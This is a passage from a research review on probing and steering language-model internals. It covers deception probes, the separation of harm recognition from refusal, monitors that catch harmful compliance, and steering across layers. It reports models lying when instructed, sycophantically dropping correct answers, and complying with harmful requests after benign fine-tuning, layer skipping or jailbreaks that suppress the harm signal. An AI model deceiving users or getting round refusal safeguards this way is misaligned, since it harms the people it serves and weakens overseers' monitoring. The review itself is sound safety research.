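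The prompt stated the truth to these models, though, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore also tested prompts that required the model to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both roles performed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. In two tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer AUROC for an inferred bit was lower, at 0.87 and 0.96.

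Besides better-separated labels, the probe trained on both roles had the advantage of about 700 training examples instead of 350, some of which were labelled lies. A developer who has never caught a model lying won't have such examples.

Jayabahu also found that a probe retrained for each prompt can fail where a fixed probe succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B received 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. New probes, each trained only on one variant's ally trials, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe from a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. Every layer curve also comes from a new probe at each point, so a drop may reflect a change in what the probe learned, with no loss of information in the hidden states. Applying a late-layer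 probe unchanged to neighbouring layers would help separate these explanations, at least where probe directions stay similar.

### Instruction, topic or deception

The main objection to deception probes is that they may detect the instruction to lie, or the topic of secrecy, instead of the lie. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the True/False probes of Long and colleagues, because every example in a given training set has the same instruction. It does apply to their comparison of features between instructions.

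Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. They then used transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with a small number of interpretable features, to trace how features influence one another on the way to the output. They started tracing at words such as "hidden" and "private" and got a list of 112 features, including a few duplicates. Of the ten that appeared most often, two were in layers 7 and 8 and eight were in layers 23 to 31. Their descriptions include "secrets/confidentiality", "data privacy" and "negation".

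Such features would respond to many honest conversations about passwords, and a model that keeps a password confidential when told to isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. Weakening the ten features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it, so they affect whether it withholds. But strengthening them, which should have increased withholding, also made it reveal the word in half of those cases. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

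There is more direct evidence that probes trained on contrasting instructions respond to the instruction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of instruction pair explains 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. They conclude that the pairs capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of particular lies, and note false alarms on honest responses. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted model responses that never stated the secret bit. None of these responses was a lie, but probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

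Other controls keep the topic constant. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions without any context, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a case as sycophantic lying if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. They paired each of these cases with one that had the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, and in which the model kept its original answer. Differences within a pair therefore can't come from the topic or from an explicit instruction to lie. The model may still have been deferring to someone it took for an expert rather than being dishonest.

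Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance on sycophantic cases, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on sycophantic cases scored above 0.95 on new ones, and one trained on all kinds of falsehood together did well on all of them. The information was therefore present and linearly readable at that layer, but a probe needed training on similar cases to detect it. If a monitor fails to flag a new kind of deception, that is only weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

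Their other test shows how much a probe's score can depend on the definition of a lie. The prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. With that label, a probe that detected literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected whether a statement matched the instruction would be near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55, so they didn't consistently detect either.

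A stricter control would sample many answers to the same prompt, keep the prompts that produced both lies and honest answers, and train a probe at every layer on the tokens of the answers. The instruction and the topic would then be identical in both groups. This control would not work at the last token of the prompt, where Long and colleagues and Jayabahu attached their main probes, because the prompt completely determines the state there. The wording of the answers would still differ, so the probes would need to be compared with a classifier that saw only the text. Boxo and colleagues compared their probes with GPT-4o reading the arguments, but the prompts for their two groups assigned different answers.

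No one has yet produced convincing layer-by-layer probe results for a model that learned to lie about something it had to infer. Jayabahu tried three times to train such a model with reinforcement learning, using the inferred bit, but the model never learned to treat allies and rivals differently.

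## Experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing

Refusal is easier to study than lying because researchers can label both the user's request and the model's response. When a model starts answering harmful requests, its hidden states may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or they may distinguish them as well as before without triggering a refusal. The refusal rate falls in either case, but a harm probe can show which one occurred. If the probe still correctly classifies the harmful requests that the model answers, the hidden states have kept the information and the problem is how the model uses it.

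This works only if the probe has learned to detect harmfulness rather than refusal. A well-behaved model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the two labels almost coincide, just as the truth and the answer did for a probe trained only on allies. The labels differ on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Behavioural tests, which need no probe, also show that models can recognise harm without refusing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal assistants, tested both whether models could identify the harm in a request and whether they refused it. Models refused 50.2% of harmful requests when they identified the harm and 24.4% when they did not. They were therefore more likely to refuse when they recognised the harm, but they still answered about half of those requests.

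### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's request to mark where the request ends and the answer starts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these tokens are missing. They therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

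The model's states grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, and by whether the model answered or refused at the last token of the template. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to refused harmful requests than to harmless ones at the end of the request, but closer to answered harmless requests at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model refused shifted in the opposite direction, from the harmless requests towards the refused harmful ones.

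Differences between group averages give a harmfulness direction at one token and a refusal direction at the other. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. Adding either vector to the states of a harmless request makes the model refuse, so that experiment can't show that the vectors represent different things. To test whether they do, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that recognising harm called for a word of agreement.

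| Request | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (vector added) | No (vector added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (vector subtracted) | No (vector added) |

The bomb example is the stronger evidence, because if the refusal direction made requests look more harmful, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly". The harmfulness direction isn't tied to one kind of word, since it produces refusals on ordinary requests and "Certainly" here.

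A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that mean refusal in context. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm than that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse.

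The difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found them most alike around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. A probe at layer 12 could easily confuse harmfulness with refusal, so a later layer may be better for telling them apart.

A model can also fail to recognise harm. Two of the three kinds of jailbreak that Chua and colleagues examined suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, either along with the refusal signal or instead of it. The harmfulness signal returned during the first 32 tokens of the answer, strongly for one kind and weakly for the other. By then the model's input includes the harmful text it has already written, which makes the harm easier to detect.

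### Changing one layer after the probe has fired

Some systems save computation by choosing which layers to run for each token. This can make a model less safe. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested FlexiDepth, which skips layers in the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With FlexiDepth, the model gave harmful answers to 41.67% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test, compared with 8.33% for the full model. Running all the layers while the model processed the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%, but running them all only while it wrote the answer left the rate at 36.4%.

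SafeDepth adds a small network called a router to an otherwise unchanged Llama model. For each token at each layer, the router uses the hidden state, the layer number and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating text to determine whether to run the layer. If the layer is skipped, a much smaller network, trained to imitate the layer's output, supplies the next hidden state. Even then, the layer still computes the vectors that later tokens need to attend to this one.

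Li and Harris trained the router partly on its own failures. For a request that had led to a harmful answer, they changed the decisions at one layer, generated a new answer, and then narrowed the change down to single tokens. They trained the router to favour the changes that made the answer safe. SafeDepth used less computation than FlexiDepth and had a lower rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, but its rate of 30.21% was still far above the full model's.

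Li and Harris trained a linear harm probe on the last input token at every layer to see whether the later layers recognise harm or act on it. The probe's AUROC reached 0.946 at layer 16. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe score at layer 20 was positive and the model still gave a harmful answer.

They then had the model either run or skip layer 21 while processing the prompt. The model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when it ran the layer, but wrote the report when it skipped the layer. Layer 16 comes before layer 21, so its hidden states and the probe's high score were identical in both runs, and whatever decided the outcome happened after layer 16.

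Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal, and 170 refusals did not change. About 3% of the refusals therefore depended on the layer that was changed. Skipping or running the layer might also have altered the harm information itself. Probing the layers after it would test this, but the scores Li and Harris give for their two example reversals come from layer 16.

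Another of their experiments replaced a single hidden state. One prompt asked for a tutorial teaching developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and another for a tutorial teaching attackers to exploit them. Li and Harris took the layer-16 state at the last input token of the attackers' prompt, put it in the same place in the developers' prompt, and let the model continue. The model wrote the developers' tutorial without the swap, but after the swap its answer began "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then outlined how developers can repair vulnerabilities.

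The model kept to the harmless task, presumably because the states at the other tokens still described it. Putting the prompt's own state back changed nothing, and a random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal-like opening. But the experiment used only one pair of prompts, and it produced a preface rather than a full refusal. The swapped state also came from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal encoded, so it may have carried a tendency to refuse as well as the information that the request was harmful.

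### Fine-tuning on reasoning, and a probe with little to predict

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

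Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe at every layer, before and after fine-tuning. The harm-perception probe distinguished 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones with about 98% accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. The safety-decision probe used only the harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse. After fine-tuning, its accuracy fell at every layer to the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

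The decision probe is weak evidence for this, because its labels come from the model's own behaviour. If fine-tuning made a model answer every request, all the labels would be the same, and no probe could beat the baseline, whatever the hidden states contained. But these models still refused about 80% and 75% of the harmful prompts, so the labels were more balanced than before.

The imbalanced labels were a problem even before fine-tuning, when the 3B model refused 274 prompts and answered 26. The decision probe first beat its baseline at layer 18, with an accuracy of 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts. With so few answered prompts, AUROC would have been a better measure than accuracy.

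The decision may also come after the token that the probe reads. Fine-tuning taught the models to write a reasoning trace before many answers. Such a trace preceded 58 of the 61 harmful answers in the 3B model and 71 of the 76 in the 7B model. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and found that fixing the trace made the choice between refusing and complying much less variable. Zhu and colleagues always used the most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined the answer, and the last prompt token could already contain it in Shannon's sense. But a linear probe there would have to anticipate the result of hundreds of words of reasoning.

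The 14B model fits this explanation. It almost never wrote out its thinking on the harmful prompts, and it did not become less safe after fine-tuning. Its decision probe improved slightly, from a peak of 95% before fine-tuning to 97% after, against a baseline of 93%. The labels were just as imbalanced, so imbalance alone doesn't prevent a probe from working.

The traces support the claim that recognition survived. In 67% of the harmful answers with a trace, the trace contained an explicit reference to safety or ethics before the model went on to help.

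Zhu and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along the direction that separates refusing from complying. In the 7B model, applying this penalty to layers 15 to 19 of 28 lowered the share of harmful answers to 11.3%, but mainly because the model wrote traces for only 18% of prompts instead of 60%. When it wrote a trace, 42% of its answers were harmful, about the same share as without the penalty.

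### A probe frozen before fine-tuning

A larger experiment avoids the problem with behavioural labels by labelling requests as harmful or harmless, so the labels stay the same when the model's behaviour changes. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harm probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which Cao and colleagues count as weakened refusal.

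They measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests lay,

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s},$$

where each $\mu$ is an average score and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. Retention is $d'$ after fine-tuning divided by $d'$ before. This shows changes that AUROC hides. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm threshold is 4. If the harmful average falls to 4, the probe misses half of the harmful requests, yet the AUROC is still 0.998.

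At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in versions whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in the rest. With its original threshold, the probe at that token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal. Zhu and colleagues also probed for harm at the end of the prompt, but they retrained the probe after fine-tuning and measured only its accuracy, which was near its ceiling, so they could easily have missed such a change.

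Retention depended on depth only at the template token, where it was lowest in the last third of the layers. At that token, the weakened models began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the request's last token, retention stayed close to 1 at every layer.

Part of the loss at the template token reflects a change in how the models encode harm, because a linear probe retrained on each weakened model had a median retention of 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the frozen probe. Retraining did not recover the rest of the separation, although even the frozen probe still ranked requests with an AUROC of at least 0.981. Fine-tuning also disturbs other information at this token, since a frozen probe for request length fell to 0.58 in weakened models and 0.72 in the others. The harm signal followed refusal much more closely than the length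 signal did. For each of the eight original models, every version with weakened refusal retained less of the harm signal than every version without weakened refusal.

The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to separate. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, median retention in the weakened models was 0.84 at the request token and 0.46 at the template token. Recognition therefore survived less completely than the main result suggests, but retention was still higher at the request token. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at the template token causes the loss of refusal.

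### Opposite verdicts from two probes

In Cao and colleagues' study, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B complied with a request for tools that scrape email addresses. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the request scored 0.90 at its last token and 0.01 at the last token of the template that follows it. A monitor at the end of the request would have flagged it, while a monitor a few tokens later, at the end of the template, would have classified it as harmless.

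Both probes had learned from harm labels, so the label alone doesn't guarantee that a probe measures recognition. At the template's last token, even a harm probe partly tracks the inclination to refuse. The original models, before any fine-tuning, show this on new collections of requests:

| Where the probe reads | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests that look harmful, flagged |
|---|---|---|
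| Last token of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token of the template | 97–99% | 47–83% |

The probe at the template catches nearly all harmful requests but also flags many harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The probe at the request rarely flags those, but at its original threshold it misses 49% to 73% of the harmful requests from new sources, so a developer would have to recalibrate it on traffic that resembles real use.

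To find out whether a fine-tuned model still recognises harm, a developer should use a probe trained on harm labels and applied at the end of the request. A refusal probe can't answer that question, because a drop in its score may mean only that the model now behaves differently. However, within a family of fine-tuned models, Cao and colleagues could use a refusal probe on the template token alone to rank versions by how much refusal had weakened, without generating any answers.

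When the harm probe fires but the refusal probe doesn't, the model is probably about to comply with a harmful request, and the monitor should block the answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector for such cases using the harmfulness signal. It correctly identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for moderation.

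## Steering at different layers

When a monitor catches a harmful request that the model is about to answer, the developer can block the answer or change it by adding a steering vector that pushes the model towards refusing. How well steering works depends heavily on the layer, and it is often weak in the late layers. Steering can fail at a layer that still holds the information the vector was meant to change, because a steering experiment only measures how the added vector affects the output. Weak steering in the late layers is therefore not enough to show that the information is gone.

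### How a layer sweep works

Most later studies build on a method from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model). Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the layer's hidden states at the two letters.

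To find the best layer, they added each layer's vector at that layer to every token after the question, and in a separate run subtracted it. They measured how much the answers changed on 50 new questions. In Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 13 of 32 and its neighbours had the largest effect for all seven behaviours. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

Panickssery and colleagues also added the layer 13 vector at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may by then have used the relevant information for further processing, so that it "can no longer be manipulated in the same way". This explanation concerns how the model uses the information, which could still be present in later layers. They also warn that using the same multipliers at every layer could have skewed the choice of the best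 layer, because the norm of hidden states grows with depth.

### Where steering works

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered models on yes-or-no questions about personality traits. For conscientiousness in Llama-8B-Instruct, steering at early layers left the answers close to the unsteered baseline, steering at layer 15 improved them, and steering at some other layers made them worse. The experiments used only one steering strength, so steering at the layers that made answers worse might have improved them at a lower strength.

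Layer and strength have to be searched together, according to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu et al., 2026). The paper found that the effective layers differ between concepts. Some concepts can be steered with many combinations of layer and strength, while others work only in a narrow range, where a small change to either setting ruins the result. Testing every concept at one fixed layer can therefore make a concept seem impossible to steer when the vector was only applied at the wrong layer.

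The best depth for steering also varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran layer sweeps for the same seven behaviours on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

### Choosing a layer from the training data

A full sweep is expensive, because someone has to generate and score answers for every combination of layer and strength. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a shortcut that uses only the hidden states from which the steering vector was built. Let $v$ be the steering vector at a layer and $\mu$ the midpoint between the two class averages. The position of a hidden state $a$ along the vector is

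$$\kappa_a = 2\,\frac{(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

The factor of 2 puts the average state with the behaviour at 1 and the average state without it at −1. The separation score $d'$, which Cao and colleagues used to track harm probes, is computed here from these positions instead of a probe's scores. The two averages are always 2 apart, so $d' = 2/s$, where $s$ is the pooled within-class standard deviation of $\kappa$. If $s$ is 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1. Multiplying every hidden state by ten changes neither $\kappa$ nor $d'$, so the growth of hidden states with depth doesn't distort the comparison between layers.

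Hundia and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full sweep of layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, which takes 110 runs for each behaviour. They tested five behaviours in three models. Steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's gain over the baseline. Trying the three highest-scoring layers and keeping the best on validation data took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97%. Each test set had only 50 questions, so the single layer's median shortfall of 0.04 corresponds to two questions.

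The medians don't show some cases where choosing the layer with the highest $d'$ failed. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer reached 0.80. For sycophancy in the same model, the chosen layer lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82.

When models wrote free text instead of choosing a letter, the result depended on which tokens supplied the steering vector. The top layer recovered a median of 89% of the best gain when the vector was averaged over all answer tokens, but only 33% when it came from the last token. The researchers also could not reliably tell from $\kappa$ whether steering had worked on an individual free-text answer. On multiple-choice questions, they could do this for behaviours with a high $d'$, but hardly at all for sycophancy and survival instinct, where $d'$ was low.

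Nguyen and colleagues got much worse results from a similar separation score. Selecting layers by this score worked worse than selecting them at random in three of five models, and in Qwen-3B, steering at the selected layer lowered the average score from 64.3% to 61.1%. They prefer a score based on how widely the differences between paired examples are spread. Selecting layers with a version that uses only the directions of those differences raised the Qwen-3B average to 71.8%, although in Qwen-7B every method stayed within a point of the baseline. The disagreement over separation could come from their use of a single steering strength or from their reading the last prompt token, but neither study isolates the cause.

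Robertson and colleagues rank layers by how closely the differences agree in direction, measured by their average cosine similarity at the last prompt token. Searching only the 15 highest-ranked layers reduced the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, chose three layers to steer separately for each prompt. On prompts where the unsteered model left room for improvement, their method achieved 93% of the gain from an exhaustive search in Llama-3-8B and 66% in Aya-Expanse-8B. Unlike their method, the search had access to the correct answers.

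A simpler method did about as well. It predicted whether to steer towards "yes" or "no" and then used one of two fixed sets of three layers. With three layers steered, the prompt-by-prompt ranking beat it in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. Much of the benefit that seemed to come from choosing layers for each prompt therefore came from matching them to the wanted answer.

### What a stronger effect costs

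Steering at the layer with the largest effect on the target behaviour may also do the most damage to general performance. Raj first chose a layer by its effect on the target behaviour, then looked for the most effective steering strength that kept accuracy losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed within that limit on all three. Raj then fixed the settings and repeated the tests on new data.

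Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases. At a budget of 1 percentage point, 32 of them had no usable steering strength, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both the behaviour and the capability tests on new data. At 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and at 5 points, 43 of 56. Some of the failures at the strictest budget may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage.

Settings that met the 3-point budget still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems outside the three protected benchmarks, by 10.2 points on average, though only 14 of the 56 individual declines were statistically clear. The free-text results are more troubling for a safety tool, because steering against refusal lowered the average refusal rating from 2.62 to 2.25 on a 4-point scale, but steering towards refusal did not raise it.

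Raj chose the layer before looking at capabilities, so these results don't show whether steering at a different layer would have produced the same change in behaviour with less loss of capability.

### A fixed vector and a longer state

Suppose a steering vector has length 10. It is 20% as long as a hidden state of length 50 at an earlier layer, but only 5% as long as one of length 200 at a later layer. The next layer normalises its input before using it, so this ratio matters more than the vector's absolute length. If the vector is perpendicular to the hidden state, it turns the shorter state by about 11 degrees and the longer one by about 3. The same vector could therefore have a much weaker effect at the later layer, even if both layers responded equally to a push of the same relative size.

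To apply a 20% push to the longer state, the researcher would need a vector of length 40. In general, a comparison on this basis replaces $h$ with

$$h + a\lVert h\rVert u,$$

where $u$ is the steering direction scaled to length one and $a$ is the same fraction at every layer. If the researcher uses an average length for each layer instead of each state's own, that average should leave out the opening token. With 99 states of length 50 and one of length 5,000, the average length is 99.5, so a nominal 10% push would really be a 20% push for nearly every token.

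Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that comparisons across layers are unreliable because activations grow with depth. This growth affects the two experiments by Panickssery and colleagues differently. In their main sweep, each layer had its own vector, which could grow along with the activations. When they moved the layer-13 vector to later layers, it kept its length, so part of the drop around layer 17 may come from scale alone. But gradual growth would not easily explain such a steep drop.

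Another natural unit for steering strength is the distance between the two class averages at the same layer. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a vision-language model, hidden states at layers 22 to 24 had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the differences between the averages for threatening and neutral scenes had lengths of 33 to 59. A steering vector as long as the hidden state would have been about seven times as long as that difference, and the researchers expected it to produce broken text.

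Layers can rank differently depending on whether steering strength is measured in class differences or as a percentage of the activation norm. Suppose the class averages are 10 apart at an early layer, where the typical norm is 50, and 20 apart at a late layer, where it is 200. Adding one full class difference is then a change of 20% of the norm at the early layer but 10% at the late one.

Steering at the same relative strength can still disturb the model by different amounts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore compares how steering directions affect the target behaviour at strengths that change next-token predictions on neutral sentences equally. Layers could be compared in the same way, by trying several relative strengths at each layer, comparing results at strengths where this side effect matches, and adding random vectors of the same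 length as a control.

Raj ran one depth comparison at equal relative strength, with vectors 20% as long as the typical hidden state. Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the effect on another, at seven depths from 25% to 75%. The average effect was about 0.036 at 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. The effect can therefore still peak in the middle layers when relative strength is equal, although this experiment measured spillover between behaviours rather than the intended effect.

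### Why late steering can fail when the information remains

The clearest counterexample comes from *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which studied emotions in models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a linear probe for emotion did best at the last layer. But steering towards joy at that layer, with a vector 12% as long as the hidden state, raised the estimated probability that the generated text was joyful by only 0.02, the same as a random vector did. The vector had not shrunk relative to the hidden state, so a smaller relative length does not explain the weak effect.

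Steering late layers has less effect partly because few or no layers remain to act on the change. A vector added at a middle layer also changes what later tokens receive through attention. The last layer's state at each token is used only to predict the next token, so steering that layer at prompt tokens before the final one can't affect the answer, whatever information their states contain.

Something similar can happen well before the last layer. In *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of vision-language models, steering at the image tokens became weaker with depth. To find out why, the researchers set all hidden states at the image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. After layer 12, this had a negligible effect on the coherence of the text, so the model had stopped depending on those positions. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern for text when they skipped late layers at earlier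 tokens.

Steering may work less well in late layers because the answer is already settled. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the word for the target emotion across the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The word typically entered the 50 highest-ranked tokens at layer 23, but steering worked best around layer 19 or 20. They conclude that steering works when a representation is stable but the output word is not yet fixed.

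This timing fits both explanations, because later layers in a single model have fewer layers after them and a more settled answer. Comparing prompts on which the model settles early with prompts on which it settles late could separate the two. At any given layer, the number of remaining layers is the same for both groups, so if settling is the cause, steering should stop working at an earlier layer on the prompts that settle early.

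Steering can also work poorly at a layer for more local reasons. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than those at neighbouring layers. Adding the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's normalisation step, instead of before it, largely removed the gap. The hidden state leaving layer 24 was the same in both cases, so missing information can't explain the vector's weaker effect there.

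A steering vector that moves all dimensions together can look weak at a late layer where a more selective change would work. Feng and colleagues steered the output of one attention head at layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, on yes-or-no questions. Steering the whole output raised accuracy from 70.5% to at most 73.7%, while steering just one of its 128 dimensions raised it to 74.5%. Steering other dimensions made the answers worse.

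For some tasks, steering works best at late layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used prompts that end in a one-token answer, such as the next day in a list of weekdays. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering had no effect at middle layers and worked only at late layers such as 22. Yet a nonlinear probe could predict the next item in a sequence with over 90% accuracy from layer 5. This suggests that steering can fail at a layer that still contains the relevant information, since otherwise the middle layers would have lost the answer and the late layers would have recovered it.

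The probe may have computed some answers itself. It was 100% accurate on geography questions, although the model answered only 60% correctly. But the prompt contains enough to work out the answer, so the information was present in Shannon's sense. Billa argues that late steering succeeds because the vector at late layers lines up with the unembedding matrix and so raises the target word's score almost directly. This suits one-token answers better than a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no single word to promote.

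Successful steering is also poor evidence that information was present, because a vector can make the model write about a subject unrelated to the prompt.

### Models that recover from steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and academic subjects while boosting an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one example, they boosted a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate probability. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still active.

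When steered, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses. The count excludes any recovery that the model didn't announce.

The choice of layer complicates these results. The autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because the results there were clearer. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process the perturbation and possibly correct it, but acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias. For Gemma-2-27B, they tried two layers and kept the one with more recoveries. These choices were reasonable for finding resistance, but the reported rates can't be used to test how it depends on depth.

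The restarts also don't show that later layers cancel the vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, without steering, the beginnings of off-topic answers. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. Irrelevant text earlier in an answer can therefore be enough to make the model restart, and the correction can happen over several tokens instead of within one pass through the layers.

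The text explains less of what happens after the restart. With steering active, answers that continued from an ordinary on-topic passage scored 30.4 for relevance, while the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Without a passage, the score was 8.7. The corrective wording may be a stronger reminder of the question, or something inside the model may be counteracting the vector.

*Stories in Space* (2026) provides more direct evidence of correction between layers. The researchers steered at a single layer and used probes at later layers to see how far the change spread. The effect disappeared after a few layers, which they interpret as self-repair. When they steered a range of layers, the effect persisted to the output. However, they used probe weights as steering vectors, which can be poor directions for steering, so the effect of another vector at the same layer might have lasted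 longer.

If later layers repair perturbations, a steering vector added at an early layer has more layers after it that can spread its effect, but also more that can remove it. This could be one reason why steering often works best at middle layers. This repair could protect a model against someone who tampers with its hidden states, but it could also weaken a vector that a developer adds to make the model safer.

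### The best layer for reading and the best for steering

Few studies measure reading and steering at every layer of the same model. The table gives the best layers for each, numbered from 0, from two studies that compared them directly. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

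| Study | Model | Best for reading | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Layer 27 (100% of depth) | Layer 20 (74%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal | Layer 25 (81%) | Layer 15 (48%) |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Layer 10 (29%) | Layer 19 (54%) |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | MDLM | Layer 8 | Layers 5–7 |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | SEDD | Same layers as steering | Layers 8–10 |

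Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy is a mistake, and that the best steering layers lie in a stable band across architectures. The second claim has less support than the first. Steering four layers of MiniCPM at once had no clear effect on joy, so that model's best single layer is uncertain, and the evidence for the band comes from the other two models.

The headline figure, that steering in the middle layers is about 26 times stronger than steering at the best layer for reading, compares four steered layers with one. Steering layer 18 alone is about 7 times stronger than steering layer 27, but even this ratio is unstable because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero.

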